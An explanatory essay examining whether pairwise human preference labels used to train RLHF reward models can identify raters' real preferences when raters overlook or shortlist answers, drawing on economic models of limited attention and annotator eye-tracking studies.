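# Can pairwise preference labels identify welfare-relevant values when raters shortlist options before comparing them?

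## How pairwise labels train a reward model, and where shortlisting enters

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person chose. AI developers collect these labels in bulk and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then use the scores to train the system released to the public. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better, instead of from numerical rewards.

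The usual statistical models treat each label as the result of a comparison. But people choosing among products, job candidates or search results often narrow the options first, by oversight or by some quick rule, and then pick the best of what is left. Economists have worked out a good deal about what can and can't be inferred from such choices. If the people who label AI answers do the same, a reward model may learn something other than what those people value, and collecting more labels of the same kind may not help.

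### How a label comes about

Developers ask for comparisons on the intuition, given in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that most people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The labels are still expensive. Lambert puts a fairly small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and a typical contract delivers its batches over six weeks. He reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them, so outsiders know current practice from a handful of published protocols.

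NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how preference labels are collected. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labelled over 40,000 tasks, with three to five people working independently on each. An annotator reads a conversation and two candidate replies from different models, rates each reply on five axes, and then either picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marks neither response as valid. The annotator also writes a sentence or two of justification, and may use a search engine but no AI tools. The NVIDIA team then discards every task on which any annotator chose "neither", keeps the three grades that agree best, averages them and rounds the result. The average conversation is 2,638 characters long and the average reply 1,695, so an annotator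 who reads everything reads about 6,000 characters per task before grading.

Other recent protocols handle ties and unreliable judgements differently. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators chose between pairs of long research reports, with no ties allowed. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the team flagged and resampled any pair finished in under three minutes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers side by side on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The team discarded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. When ten participants rejudged 75 of the pairs three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

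Designers clearly add safeguards like these because they expect some people not to read. The safeguards work best against those who read the least. A timer will catch someone who skims both reports in two minutes, but not someone who spends twelve minutes on Report 1 and none on Report 2.

Most of this detail is lost before training. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, nearly everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", whatever scale the raters used. Anthropic's early work in 2022 offered raters eight grades and also collapsed them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* marks Response 1 as chosen if the overall grade is negative and Response 2 if it is positive. Ties are usually dropped. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the public dataset MultiPref, ignores them in both training and evaluation, although they make up 26% of the annotations. The reward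 model receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no record of how much of the rejected response the rater read.

### How the scores come out of the labels

The standard way to turn these records into scores is much older than RLHF. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

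P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equivalently, the log odds of choosing A equal r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also recover the score gap from raters' choices. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the score gap is about 1. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 2*, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

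Training fits the reward model by minimizing its average penalty. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose 100 raters label one pair and 73 choose A. If the model scores both answers equally, the average penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.58 if the model scores A higher by 1, but rises to 0.67 at a gap of 2, because the model then gives too low a probability to the 27 choices of B. The penalty is lowest at a gap of 0.99, which matches the result from the formula.

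Real datasets seldom hold a hundred labels for one pair. The usual reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces a single score for each answer. It learns from many thousands of pairs with one or a few labels each, so it has to generalise. It gives higher scores to answers with features that tend to go with being chosen, including on prompts no rater saw. The labels don't record why the raters chose as they did, so the model is fitted without that information.

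Developers then optimise the system against the scores. The simplest method in Lambert's lecture is rejection sampling, in which developers generate ten to thirty or more answers per prompt, keep those the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the system on them. Reinforcement learning pushes the system towards high-scoring answers more directly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the system on the pairs without a separate reward model. It has the same problem because, as Xing notes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), it keeps the same assumed link between choices and score differences.

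### What "chosen over" takes for granted

Reward-model training treats "the rater chose A over B" as meaning "the rater finds A better than B", with some noise. Economists have long made the same inference, which they call revealed preference, but it holds only if the rater considered B. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives an example where this condition fails. Someone searches the web, looks only at the first page of results and picks the best item there, but would have preferred an item on page two. An observer who knows only that both items were available, and which one the person took, will wrongly conclude that the person prefers the item from page one. This error occurs even though the searcher has a stable preference and acted on it sensibly.

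The menu is the set of options shown to the chooser in one task, so an ordinary pairwise task has a menu of two. The consideration set is the part of the menu that the chooser weighs. For the web searcher, the menu is the full list of results and the consideration set is page one. Shortlisting is any first stage, deliberate or not, that removes options before the comparison. A two-stage choice is shortlisting followed by choice of the best remaining option.

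Economists took the notion of a consideration set from marketing research. Masatlioglu and colleagues credit the term to that literature, citing Wright and Barbour in 1977; researchers there had seen that buyers do not look at every brand on sale. The idea builds on older work in psychology. Herbert Simon remarked in 1957 that considering every alternative can be as hard as comparing them, and Donald Broadbent argued a year later that people filter incoming information to avoid overloading a limited capacity. Economists then asked what an outsider who sees only the final choice can still infer. Their answers depend on assumptions about how the first stage behaves. For instance, they may assume it is an attention filter, meaning that removing an option the chooser had ignored does not change which options the chooser considers.

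That is a question about identification, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would fit only one answer to the question asked. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters chose A. Perhaps all 100 read both answers, and A is moderately better by their own standards. Or perhaps 46 read only A and chose it, while the other 54 read both, had no preference and split evenly, which also gives A 73 votes. The Bradley–Terry fit returns a gap of about 1 in both cases, and a million more raters behaving in the same way would only make the 73% estimate more precise. So the labels identify the choice share, but by themselves they don't show whether anyone prefers A. The main views differ on whether some reasonable assumption about raters, or some extra measurement, can settle the matter.

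This worry also comes up within machine learning. Truong's course slides *Human Preference Models* present the same choice models as tools for machine learning, and list limited attention and the power of defaults among the standard criticisms of them.

A welfare preference is the ranking taken to reflect what is good for a person, which can differ from the ranking the person's choices display. Shortlisting can cause this difference when a rater leaves unread an answer that would have served them better. The two rankings can also differ after a careful comparison, for example if the rater falls for flattery. Lambert's lecture cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different things and that a theory built on choice alone is too thin.

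In labelling, unlike shopping, the person choosing is often not the person who will use the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, but NVIDIA's annotators had to follow a written order of priorities that put overall helpfulness first. Lambert considers it an open question whether paid annotators follow such instructions or their own values, so even a label that expresses a preference may not express the annotator's own.

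### Three places where an answer can drop out

A rater might be shown four answers, A, B, C and D, to a question about removing candle wax from a wooden table. D is below the bottom of the window, and the rater never scrolls down to it because they have already found a good enough answer. C describes the best method of the four but mentions in passing that lighter fluid also works. Under the instructions, raters must reject any answer that recommends a flammable solvent, so the rater rejects C after a glance. The rater reads A and B in full and picks A. The software then stores three pairwise labels: A over B, A over C and A over D.

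The three records have the same form, and the fitting penalty applies to them in the same way, but only "A over B" comes from a comparison. "A over C" was recorded because C broke a rule, so it doesn't show which of the two would do more for the table. "A over D" reflects only where D happened to be on the screen.

Shortlisting can enter because the rater never properly examines an answer, because a quick criterion removes one, or because software converts a pick from several answers into pairs that the rater never compared. Only the conversion requires more than two answers. A rater shown only A and D can still leave D unread, and the solvent rule still determines the choice when only A and C are shown.

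The direct evidence on whether raters read both answers in full is recent and rather thin. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and answer pairs, so that 300 crowdworkers had to uncover the words with a mouse as they read. Three people labelled each pair. They often decided before they finished reading, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16). The skipped words clustered near the ends of the answers. The researchers guess that people recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. If so, they did consider that answer, though briefly, and the label may be sound.

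The study gives some support to this milder interpretation, since raters who disagreed had uncovered about as much of the text as raters who agreed. But agreement is an imperfect test, because two raters who skip the same paragraph can agree without either having considered it. The team also dropped the 1.9% of trials in which a participant uncovered less than a tenth of the words. Some of these may have been accidental clicks, and others may have been the clearest cases of a rater not considering an answer. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that reading through a moving window is slow and unnatural, so raters may read different amounts on an ordinary screen.

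Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, avoided the blurring by tracking gaze through webcams while 59 crowdworkers questioned language models and judged the replies. The workers attended mostly to the early part of a reply. Their reading styles varied widely, and one group barely read the responses, even though quality control had already removed 24 workers. Webcam tracking is crude, however, and de Langis and colleagues had rejected it as too imprecise for small reading movements. The two studies make it hard to believe that every rater reads every answer, but they don't show how often a rater fails to weigh one.

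A rater who has seen an answer, or at least its outline, can rule it out with a quick check. Xing lists fluency, length, format and confidence as cues for this, and Lambert's textbook adds prefix bias, where the opening of an answer has an outsized influence on the choice. These cues shortlist answers only if the rater applies them before the full comparison. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, so length breaks ties after everything else has been weighed. An annotator in a hurry could instead start by comparing lengths and drop the longer response, and the label would be identical.

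Safety rules are a harder case, because the criterion may be something the rater or the developer values. What the labels show then depends on how the protocol handles the pair. Wang and colleagues had annotators flag and skip any task whose prompt asked for unsafe content, so those tasks produced no label. If such pairs were kept and raters were told to reject the unsafe reply, the labels would reflect little besides the rule. Economists model such choices with the rational shortlist method, in which one fixed criterion eliminates options and a second picks from the rest.

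Some pairwise labels are derived from a choice among several options. Image generators such as Midjourney routinely show several pictures at once, and according to Lambert's textbook, their makers train on which one the user selects. Annotators for the Community Alignment text dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), also choose a preferred response from a set of candidates. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of whether preference data reward agreeing with the user, took 3,144 four-way choices from that dataset's English portion and paired each winner with each of its three rivals, which gave 9,432 comparisons.

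If the annotators weighed all four candidates, the 9,432 pairs follow from comparisons they made. If each annotator seriously weighed only two, then 6,288 of the pairs, or two in every three, would record comparisons that nobody made. Written reasons might help to tell these cases apart, and annotators gave them for 44% of comparisons in the full dataset. The sample reason in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* praises Response D for its measured advice and mentions none of the other candidates.

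## The view that a pairwise choice alone reveals no preference

The most sceptical view of pairwise labels is that no number of them can show which answer a rater prefers. The argument rests on a model of choice that Masatlioglu and colleagues built to recover the preferences of people who overlook some of their options. The model can recover some preferences from choices among larger sets of options, but none from choices between only two.

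### A stable preference behind an attention filter

In the model, a chooser has a stable preference, meaning a complete ranking of the options with no cycles. From each menu, the chooser considers at least one option, possibly ignoring others, and picks the best of those considered. An observer sees the menu and the choice, but not the ranking or which options the chooser considered.

With no further assumption the observer can learn nothing, because any choice fits the story that the chooser ignored everything else. So Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that the first stage is an attention filter. If Γ(S) stands for the consideration set in menu S, the condition is:

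if y is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S without y) = Γ(S)

Many ordinary ways of narrowing a menu are attention filters, meaning that removing an option the person ignored doesn't change which options they consider. A buyer who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers will look at the same three if the tenth cheapest closes. The same goes for someone who considers only the cheapest car, the safest and the most fuel-efficient, or who visits only the bike shop with the widest range. People who don't know they are overlooking an option can't react to its removal. Someone who rationally chooses what to inspect also satisfies the condition, unless the menu itself carries information about the options, because losing an option they had already decided to skip gives them no reason to inspect a different one. A rater who reads only the two shortest answers on the screen is using an attention filter too.

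The condition can fail when a menu is overwhelming. A rater faced with eight long answers might read only the first, but read several if one of the ignored answers were removed. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Overload*, allow for this. They assume instead that adding options to a menu never makes a chooser more likely to consider an option already on it.

### What a choice reversal reveals

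Suppose a chooser picks x from some menu, but picks something else once y is removed. The chooser must have considered y in the original menu, because otherwise, by the filter condition, removing y would have left the consideration set unchanged, and so the choice too. Since the chooser considered y but picked x, x must rank above y.

That is the easy half of Theorem 1 in *Revealed Attention*. Reversals can also be chained. If one shows that x is better than y and another that y is better than z, then x is better than z. The harder half is that the choices reveal no other preferences. If no reversal or chain of reversals puts x above y, then some ranking with y above x fits all the choices equally well. To prove this, Masatlioglu and colleagues take any ranking that respects the reversals and suppose that, in every menu, the chooser considers the chosen option and everything ranked below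 it but overlooks everything ranked above it. This always gives a valid attention filter and reproduces the observed choices.

Choices reveal a preference only if it appears in every ranking that, paired with some filter, fits those choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues set this strict standard so that a policymaker could act on a revealed preference without any risk of being wrong about it, provided the model holds.

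Their main example is a chooser who seems to go round in circles, picking x over y, y over z and z over x, and who picks x when all three are on offer. They give two rival explanations:

| Menu | Choice | Options considered if the ranking is z, x, y | Options considered if the ranking is x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | x, y | x, y, z |
| x, y | x | x, y | x, y |
| y, z | y | y | y, z |
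| x, z | z | x, z | z |

In the first explanation, z is the chooser's favourite, but they overlook it whenever y is present. In the second, z is their least favourite, and they pick it over x only because they overlook x when x and z are the only options. Both explanations must rank x above y, because removing y from the full menu changes the choice from x to z, so the chooser must have considered y in the full menu and still chosen x. The ranking x, then z, then y also fits the choices, but the three rankings with y above x do not.

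The evidence that x beats y comes entirely from the first and last rows of the table, and the conclusion would not follow without the first. The second row, where the chooser faced only x and y and picked x, adds no evidence.

### Why pairs produce no reversals

Pairwise labels consist entirely of rows like the second one. Suppose a rater picks x from the pair {x, y}. To learn whether x is better than y, the observer would have to remove y and see the rater switch from x to another option. But removing y leaves only x, so the rater has to pick x again. A pair therefore can't produce a choice reversal, and without reversals there can be no chains.

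It follows that any set of pairwise choices is consistent with every possible ranking. We can also show this directly. For any labels and any ranking, we can assume that the rater read both answers where the label agrees with the ranking, and only the chosen answer where it disagrees. This satisfies the filter condition, because removing the unread answer leaves a menu of one answer, which the rater must consider.

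The explanation must also extend to larger menus that the rater never saw. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) warn in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that earlier researchers skipped this check. The explanation passes easily if we assume that the rater would consider every answer in any menu of three or more. The filter condition applies only when a rater ignores an answer, so it holds automatically in those menus.

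Four answers make six pairs, which a rater can label in 64 different ways, and the answers can be ranked in 24 ways. All 1,536 combinations of labels and ranking fit the model, so the labels don't rule out any ranking. With ten answers, a rater could label all 45 pairs and still leave all 3,628,800 rankings possible.

The result does not depend on allowing for contrived-sounding raters who read everything in a menu of three but only one answer in a menu of two. *Attention Overload* rules them out by assuming that adding rivals never makes a rater more likely to consider an answer. Cattaneo and colleagues still find that if there is no limit on how often people consider only one option of a pair, "binary choice alone yields no strict comparison".

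### Consistent raters and larger datasets

Even a perfectly consistent rater's choices can fail to reveal their preferences. Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C and A over C. The rater may think A is best and C worst. But the same three labels could come from a rater who only ever reads the shorter of the two answers on the screen, if A is the shortest and C the longest. Always picking the shorter answer keeps the labels consistent, even if the rater would rank C first and A last after reading everything.

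Larger menus don't help if a rater's choices from every possible menu fit a single ranking, because those choices contain no reversals, and without reversals we can't infer any preferences under the attention-filter model. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) give an example in which someone picks x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w} and y from {y, w}. If the person considered every option, x is the best of the four, but if we know only that they used an attention filter, x could be the worst.

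So the model can identify preferences only from people whose choices look irrational. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, call this paradoxical and prove that it holds for a class of two-stage models, including four of the best known. They also show that choices reveal something in these models only if the chooser picks x from one menu and y from another when both menus contain x and y. Two different pairs share at most one option, so they can't conflict in this way. Pairwise choices can form longer cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, but these cycles reveal nothing by themselves. If all the labels are pairwise, a rater's preferences therefore can't be identified even when the labels are inconsistent.

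Real raters also contradict themselves on a single pair, as in the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A model in which the same menu always leads to the same choice can't describe this. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) keep the preference fixed but let the consideration set vary from one occasion to the next. Their main assumption is that removing an option from the menu never lowers the chance of considering exactly a given set that excludes it. Under this assumption, a drop in choice share replaces the choice reversal as evidence of preference. If people pick A less often once B is removed, they prefer A to B. These drops, and chains of them, again reveal every preference that choices can identify under the model.

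Removing B from a pair can't lower A's share, because A is then the only option and its share rises to 100%. If A's share of the pair is 73%, as in the earlier example, the raters might all prefer A but overlook it 27% of the time, or they might equally well all prefer B but overlook it 73% of the time. More labels for this pair can't favour either explanation, because the observer still has no larger menu to compare the pair with. Xing similarly concludes that, in reward modelling, passively collected comparisons can't in general separate reward, attention and default tendencies.

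### How much weight the result can bear

The result limits what labels alone can rule out, but labels can still be evidence. Someone who is confident that raters nearly always read both answers can reasonably take a 73% share for A as a sign that A is better. That confidence has to come from other evidence, because the labels could look the same if raters often read only one answer.

A more serious complaint is that the model assumes so little that almost any choices fit it. Freer and Nosratabadi tested it on an experiment in which 113 students at Waseda University chose among ten ways of spreading a payment of 2,400 yen over three dates. Each student made 20 choices, from menus of two to eight options. Every student's choices fitted the model, but so did those of 96% of simulated students who chose at random. The model revealed no preference at all for 63% of the real students, and on average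 it revealed about one pairwise preference per student out of a possible 45. Assuming full attention would have revealed about 28, though only about a third of the students chose consistently enough to fit that assumption.

These students mostly chose from menus larger than two, where reversals were possible, and the model still recovered very little about their preferences. This could mean that inattention hides most of what people want. It seems at least as likely that the model allows many patterns of inattention that hardly anyone displays. The choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

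### What a few larger menus can add

Theorem 1 is stated for an observer who has seen a choice from every possible menu. Ten options give 1,013 menus of two or more, and nobody collects data on all of them. An observer with less data will often have seen a choice from a menu but not from that menu with only y removed.

De Clippel and Rozen worked out what such an observer can still infer. Suppose a rater picks A from {A, B, C, D} but B from {A, B}. Removing C and D together changed the choice, so the rater must have considered at least one of them in the larger menu. That means A is better than C or better than D, but the observer can't tell which.

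The general rule applies when the chooser picks different options from two menus and both picks were available in both menus. Then either the first pick ranks above something found only in the first menu, or the second pick ranks above something found only in the second. De Clippel and Rozen prove that a ranking fits the data if and only if it satisfies every statement of this kind. Pairwise labels never produce such a statement, so they leave every ranking open.

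Knowing only that A beats C or D can still lead to a definite conclusion. If other choices show that C and D both beat E, then A beats E in either case. Freer and Nosratabadi provide an algorithm that searches for such conclusions.

Limited data also bring a trap, which is the reason for checking the menus that nobody saw. De Clippel and Rozen give an example with six menus (relabelled here):

| Menu | Choice |
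|---|---|
| A, D | D |
| D, E | E |
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, D | A |
| B, C, D | B |
| B, D, E | D |

No attention filter can produce these choices. Checking only the six observed menus would not reveal this, because some ranking and consideration sets fit all six. The contradiction arises when the chooser faces only B and C. Removing C from {A, C, D} moves the choice from A to D, so the chooser prefers A to C. They nevertheless picked C from {A, B, C}, so they must have ignored A there and would still pick C if A were removed. By the same reasoning, they prefer D to B, so they must have ignored D when picking B from {B, C, D} and would still pick B if D were removed. They would therefore have to pick both B and C from {B, C}.

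De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing whether limited data fit the model is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The test becomes easy if, whenever two menus conflict, the data also include a choice from the options they share. Pairs can help here, because removing one answer from a menu of three leaves a pair.

### Three ways out

Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that someone may have to judge a person's welfare even when that person's choices reveal too little about it, and they list three remedies. The first is to collect other data, such as eye-tracking records, that show what the chooser considered. The second is to assume more about attention, for instance that the chooser considers at least two options. The third is to apply some other welfare criterion, provided it never overrides a preference revealed by the choices.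 Pairwise labels alone reveal no preferences, so this condition would not exclude any criterion.

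## The view that raters do compare when there are only two answers

Pairwise labels reveal nothing under the attention-filter model because the model allows a rater to pick one answer without weighing the other. This is an odd assumption when the rater sees only two answers and is asked which is better, since a rater who weighs only one has not done the task. If raters nearly always do the task, the sceptical result hardly applies to them.

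Masatlioglu and colleagues themselves noted that if people always consider at least two options, their choices from pairs reveal their entire ranking. Freer and Nosratabadi developed this point into a family of models. They object that the standard model removes comparison from decisions that mostly involve trade-offs.

### The attention floor

An attention floor is the smallest number of options that a model assumes a chooser considers in any menu. If the floor is k, the chooser considers at least k options, or everything when the menu holds fewer than k:

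size of Γ(S) ≥ min(size of S, k)

Γ is still an attention filter, and the chooser still picks the best option they consider. With a floor of one, this reduces to the model of Masatlioglu and colleagues, and a floor as large as the largest menu means full attention. In between, a floor of k amounts to assuming at least k − 1 comparisons. For example, someone can find the best of three options by comparing two of them and then comparing the winner with the third.

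For pairwise labels, the only increase in the minimum shortlist size that matters is from one to two. With a minimum of two, the rater considers both answers in every pair, so a label "A over B" means that the rater ranks A above B. Four answers allow 64 sets of labels, and without a minimum of two, each set fits all 24 rankings. With that minimum, 24 of the 64 sets fit exactly one ranking each. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and fit no ranking.

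So under this assumption, pairwise labels reveal the rater's whole ranking, and they can also prove the assumption wrong. If a rater's labels run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), the rater either lacked a stable ranking or didn't always consider both answers. But some failures produce no circles. The rater from the previous section who reads only the shorter answer would pass this test, and the observer would mistake a ranking by length for a ranking by quality.

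Reading a ranking directly off the labels also takes a lot of them. Ten options make 45 pairs, which Freer and Nosratabadi regard as too many even for a laboratory experiment. Nine labels would be enough if they happened to cover every pair of neighbours in the ranking, but nobody knows those pairs in advance. Developers don't attempt this. NVIDIA's annotators compared two replies per task, so each task gives one comparison and the replies can't form a cycle. Any longer ranking comes from the reward model's generalisation across prompts, so even if raters always compare when there are only two answers, that supports only the individual labels.

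### Three choices with and without a floor

A floor helps with larger menus too, although the conclusions there often contain an "or". Freer and Nosratabadi's example, in which the standard model could not even show that x wasn't the worst option, now gives the following:

| Menu | Choice | What a floor of two implies |
|---|---|---|
| x, z | x | x beats z |
| y, w | y | y beats w |
| x, y, w | x | x beats y, or x beats w |

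The last row implies that x beats w, so only y can rank above x. The chooser considered x and at least one rival, but we don't know which. If the rival was y, then x beats y, and since y beats w, x also beats w. If the rival was w, x beats w directly.

Without a floor, all 24 rankings of the four options fit these three choices. With a floor of two, five rankings remain, and x comes first in three of them and second in the other two. Full attention, a much stronger assumption, would narrow the five to three, all with x first.

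### The payment experiment with a floor

A model can look better than it is on small examples, so Freer and Nosratabadi tested versions with different floors on data from Inoue and Shirai's payment experiment, where the standard model recovered nothing for 63% of the students. Simulations of random choosers show how easily chance alone would satisfy each version.

| Attention floor | Students whose choices fit | Random choosers who fit | Average preferences revealed, out of 45 |
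|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% | about 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 9 |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 16 |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 20 |
| 8 (full attention) | 34% | 0% | 28 |

Raising the minimum from one to two loses one student, but the choices then reveal at least 5 preferences for every remaining student and 9 on average, about a third of what full attention would give. The option that comes out best for each student now beats about four of the other nine on average, up from fewer than one.

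The gap in fit between the real and the random students is a better measure of success than the fit alone, because a model that fits both equally well doesn't explain the real students' choices. The gap is 4 percentage points with a floor of one, 53 with a floor of two, peaks at 68 with a floor of four, and is 34 under full attention. These students apparently weighed several options but not all of them.

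This is good evidence that a floor of two fits the choices almost as well as a floor of one, but weaker evidence that people compare. Any choices that fit a floor of two also fit a floor of one, so passing the test can't rule out the sceptical explanation that people don't compare. A student who always took the plan with the largest first payment, without looking at the others, would pass at every floor.

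The result is also hard to apply to labelling because the experiment provides little evidence about what people do with a pair. Freer and Nosratabadi report that their findings hold up when they drop the two-option menus from the data. This is a strength of their method, which gets information from larger menus by combining the "or" statements, but it means the findings don't depend on how people handled pairs. An AI answer also takes far longer to read than three payment amounts, which a student can take in within seconds.

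### Raters who sometimes consider only one answer

The assumption that a rater always considers at least two answers fails if the rater's attention lapses even once. *A Random Attention Model*, by Cattaneo and colleagues, allows for such lapses. They concede that their basic assumption may reveal little about preferences by itself, but find that it reveals much more when they add a restriction on attention in pairs. A simple restriction of this kind limits how often a rater considers only one answer.

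Suppose one rater labels the same pair many times and prefers B. They pick B whenever they consider both answers, and they pick A only when they consider A alone. A's share of the labels therefore equals how often the rater considers A alone. If that happens at most 30% of the time, A's share can't exceed 30%, so a larger share would show that the rater prefers A.

A cap of zero is the same as the floor of two, and a cap of 100% gives the sceptical result. In the earlier example, A had a 73% share. If the rater actually preferred B, they would have to consider A alone on 73% of occasions, which is hard to believe of someone paid to compare. This is probably the best argument for pairwise labels, because it holds even for careless raters as long as they lapse less often than they pick the winner.

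However, the cap can differ between the two answers. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a model by Manzini and Mariotti in which each option has its own fixed, independent chance of being considered, and the chooser always considers at least one. If both answers have an 80% chance, the rater considers each of them alone about 17% of the time. If A is short and has a 90% chance, while B is long and has a 50% chance, the rater considers A alone 47% of the time and B alone only 5%. A would then need to be chosen more than 47% of the time to count as preferred, while 6% would be enough for B. A cap that is correct on average for a whole dataset could therefore still mislead about pairs of unequal length.

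With a cap of 30% on both answers, the preferred one must win at least 70% of the labels. A 60–40 split would imply both that the rater prefers A to B and that they prefer B to A, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Perhaps the rater lapses more often than we assumed, or perhaps they considered both answers every time and wavered because the two were nearly equally good. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split is an ordinary sign of a small gap in scores, but in the random attention model all the randomness comes from attention.

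Repeat judgements suggest that wavering matters. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what we would expect if each participant picked their usual answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If lapses caused all the other picks, they would account for 20% of the total, which is under a 30% cap. But the team found the "slightly better" judgements so inconsistent that it kept only the "much better" ones for testing its models. Hesitation between similar answers would explain that inconsistency, while there is no obvious reason for lapses of attention to be more common on close calls.

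### Raters who want different things

Hardly any dataset has one rater labelling a pair dozens of times, so the shares come from pooling raters. Cattaneo and colleagues allow this only if the raters have the same preference, although their attention may differ. The 30% rule fails without that condition. Suppose 100 raters all read both answers, and 40 prefer A while 60 prefer B. Both shares exceed 30%, so the rule would declare each answer better than the other.

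We can still infer what most raters prefer, but only from a bigger lead. We again assume that at most 30% of raters lapse, and also that lapses are unrelated to raters' preferences. In the worst case, 30 of the 100 raters consider only A and pick it. If the other 70 read both answers and split evenly, A gets another 35 votes. So A needs more than 65% of the votes before we can conclude that a majority prefers it.

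Lapses may well be related to taste. Perhaps the raters who would have preferred B, a long and careful answer, are too busy to finish reading it. Then all 30 of the votes from lapses could come from raters who would have preferred B, and A would need more than 80% of the votes to show that most raters prefer it. If lapses are unrelated to taste, a 73% share for A shows that at least 61% of raters prefer it, but if they can be related, the same share guarantees only 43%. For a single rater who chose A 73% of the time, the cap on lapses was enough by itself to establish which answer the rater preferred.

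How much raters disagree depends on the material, and fiction must be near the extreme. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates judged 60 pairs of AI-written stories. One story in each pair came from a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it writes. On average, two readers agreed on 53.8% of judgements, where chance would give 50%. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 37%. Each reader seemed to weigh the same qualities from pair to pair, so the researchers suspect real differences in taste, though they acknowledge that seven people are too few to be sure. Readers also could not declare a tie, so some of the apparent disagreement may have been indifference.

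For stories like these, a pooled share reflects the mix of readers more than it reflects either story. Raters should agree more when judging whether a piece of code runs, so the single-preference assumption is more plausible there.

### Did the raters look at both answers?

Everything so far depends on how often a rater considers only one answer. None of the recent studies of people judging AI answers measures this directly, but several provide indirect evidence.

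For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory. The questions and answers came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Participants read and rated one answer, then the other, before choosing between them. The answers were short, averaging 58 words, and the researchers had picked the two most contrasting ones for each question. Every participant had at least a master's degree and could decline questions they felt unqualified to judge.

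Participants' eyes never rested on about half of the words, but in ordinary reading the eyes also jump over many words that the reader still takes in. Participants spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers than on chosen ones, which seems to conflict with the finding of de Langis and colleagues that raters skip more of the answer they reject. Both findings can be true, because a reader may slow down over a dubious sentence and then give up on the rest. Length may also explain the extra time, since the rejected answers were shorter and people who finish a short text often go back over it. The comparison is also weaker because the labels "chosen" and "rejected" came from the original dataset, not from the participants.

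For the attention floor, the main limitation is the procedure. Each answer appeared alone on the screen, and participants had to rate both before they could make the final choice. The study therefore shows that people engage with both answers when the interface leaves them little alternative, but it can't show what they would do with two answers side by side.

Chang and colleagues put the answers side by side in their webcam study, which included 695 comparison tasks and also recorded mouse movements. Of the 83 workers they had before filtering, 39 fell below a cut-off either for how much of their gaze landed on the answers or for how far they got into the text. The researchers then checked the workers' written summaries of their conversations to decide whom to remove.

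Nearly half of the workers fell below a cut-off, but inattentive raters produced a much smaller share of the labels, which is the share that matters for a reward model. The 24 workers whom the researchers removed had done only 9.4% of the tasks, and 27 workers did 80% of them. Webcam tracking also makes errors, so some workers may have looked inattentive because of a poor camera. On the other hand, these workers knew they were on camera, and 15 of those below a cut-off stayed in the data.

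Chang and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which answer a worker preferred. It was right 55% of the time from the text alone and 64% of the time with the gaze and mouse records. The further a worker had read into the right-hand answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off.

This link between reading and choosing fits two explanations. Workers may have picked an answer because it was the only one they had read properly, which would be shortlisting. Or they may have looked at both answers, found one worse, and read on in the one they preferred. Still, 64% is not very high. If workers routinely chose the only answer they had looked at, a record of where they looked should have predicted their choices much better.

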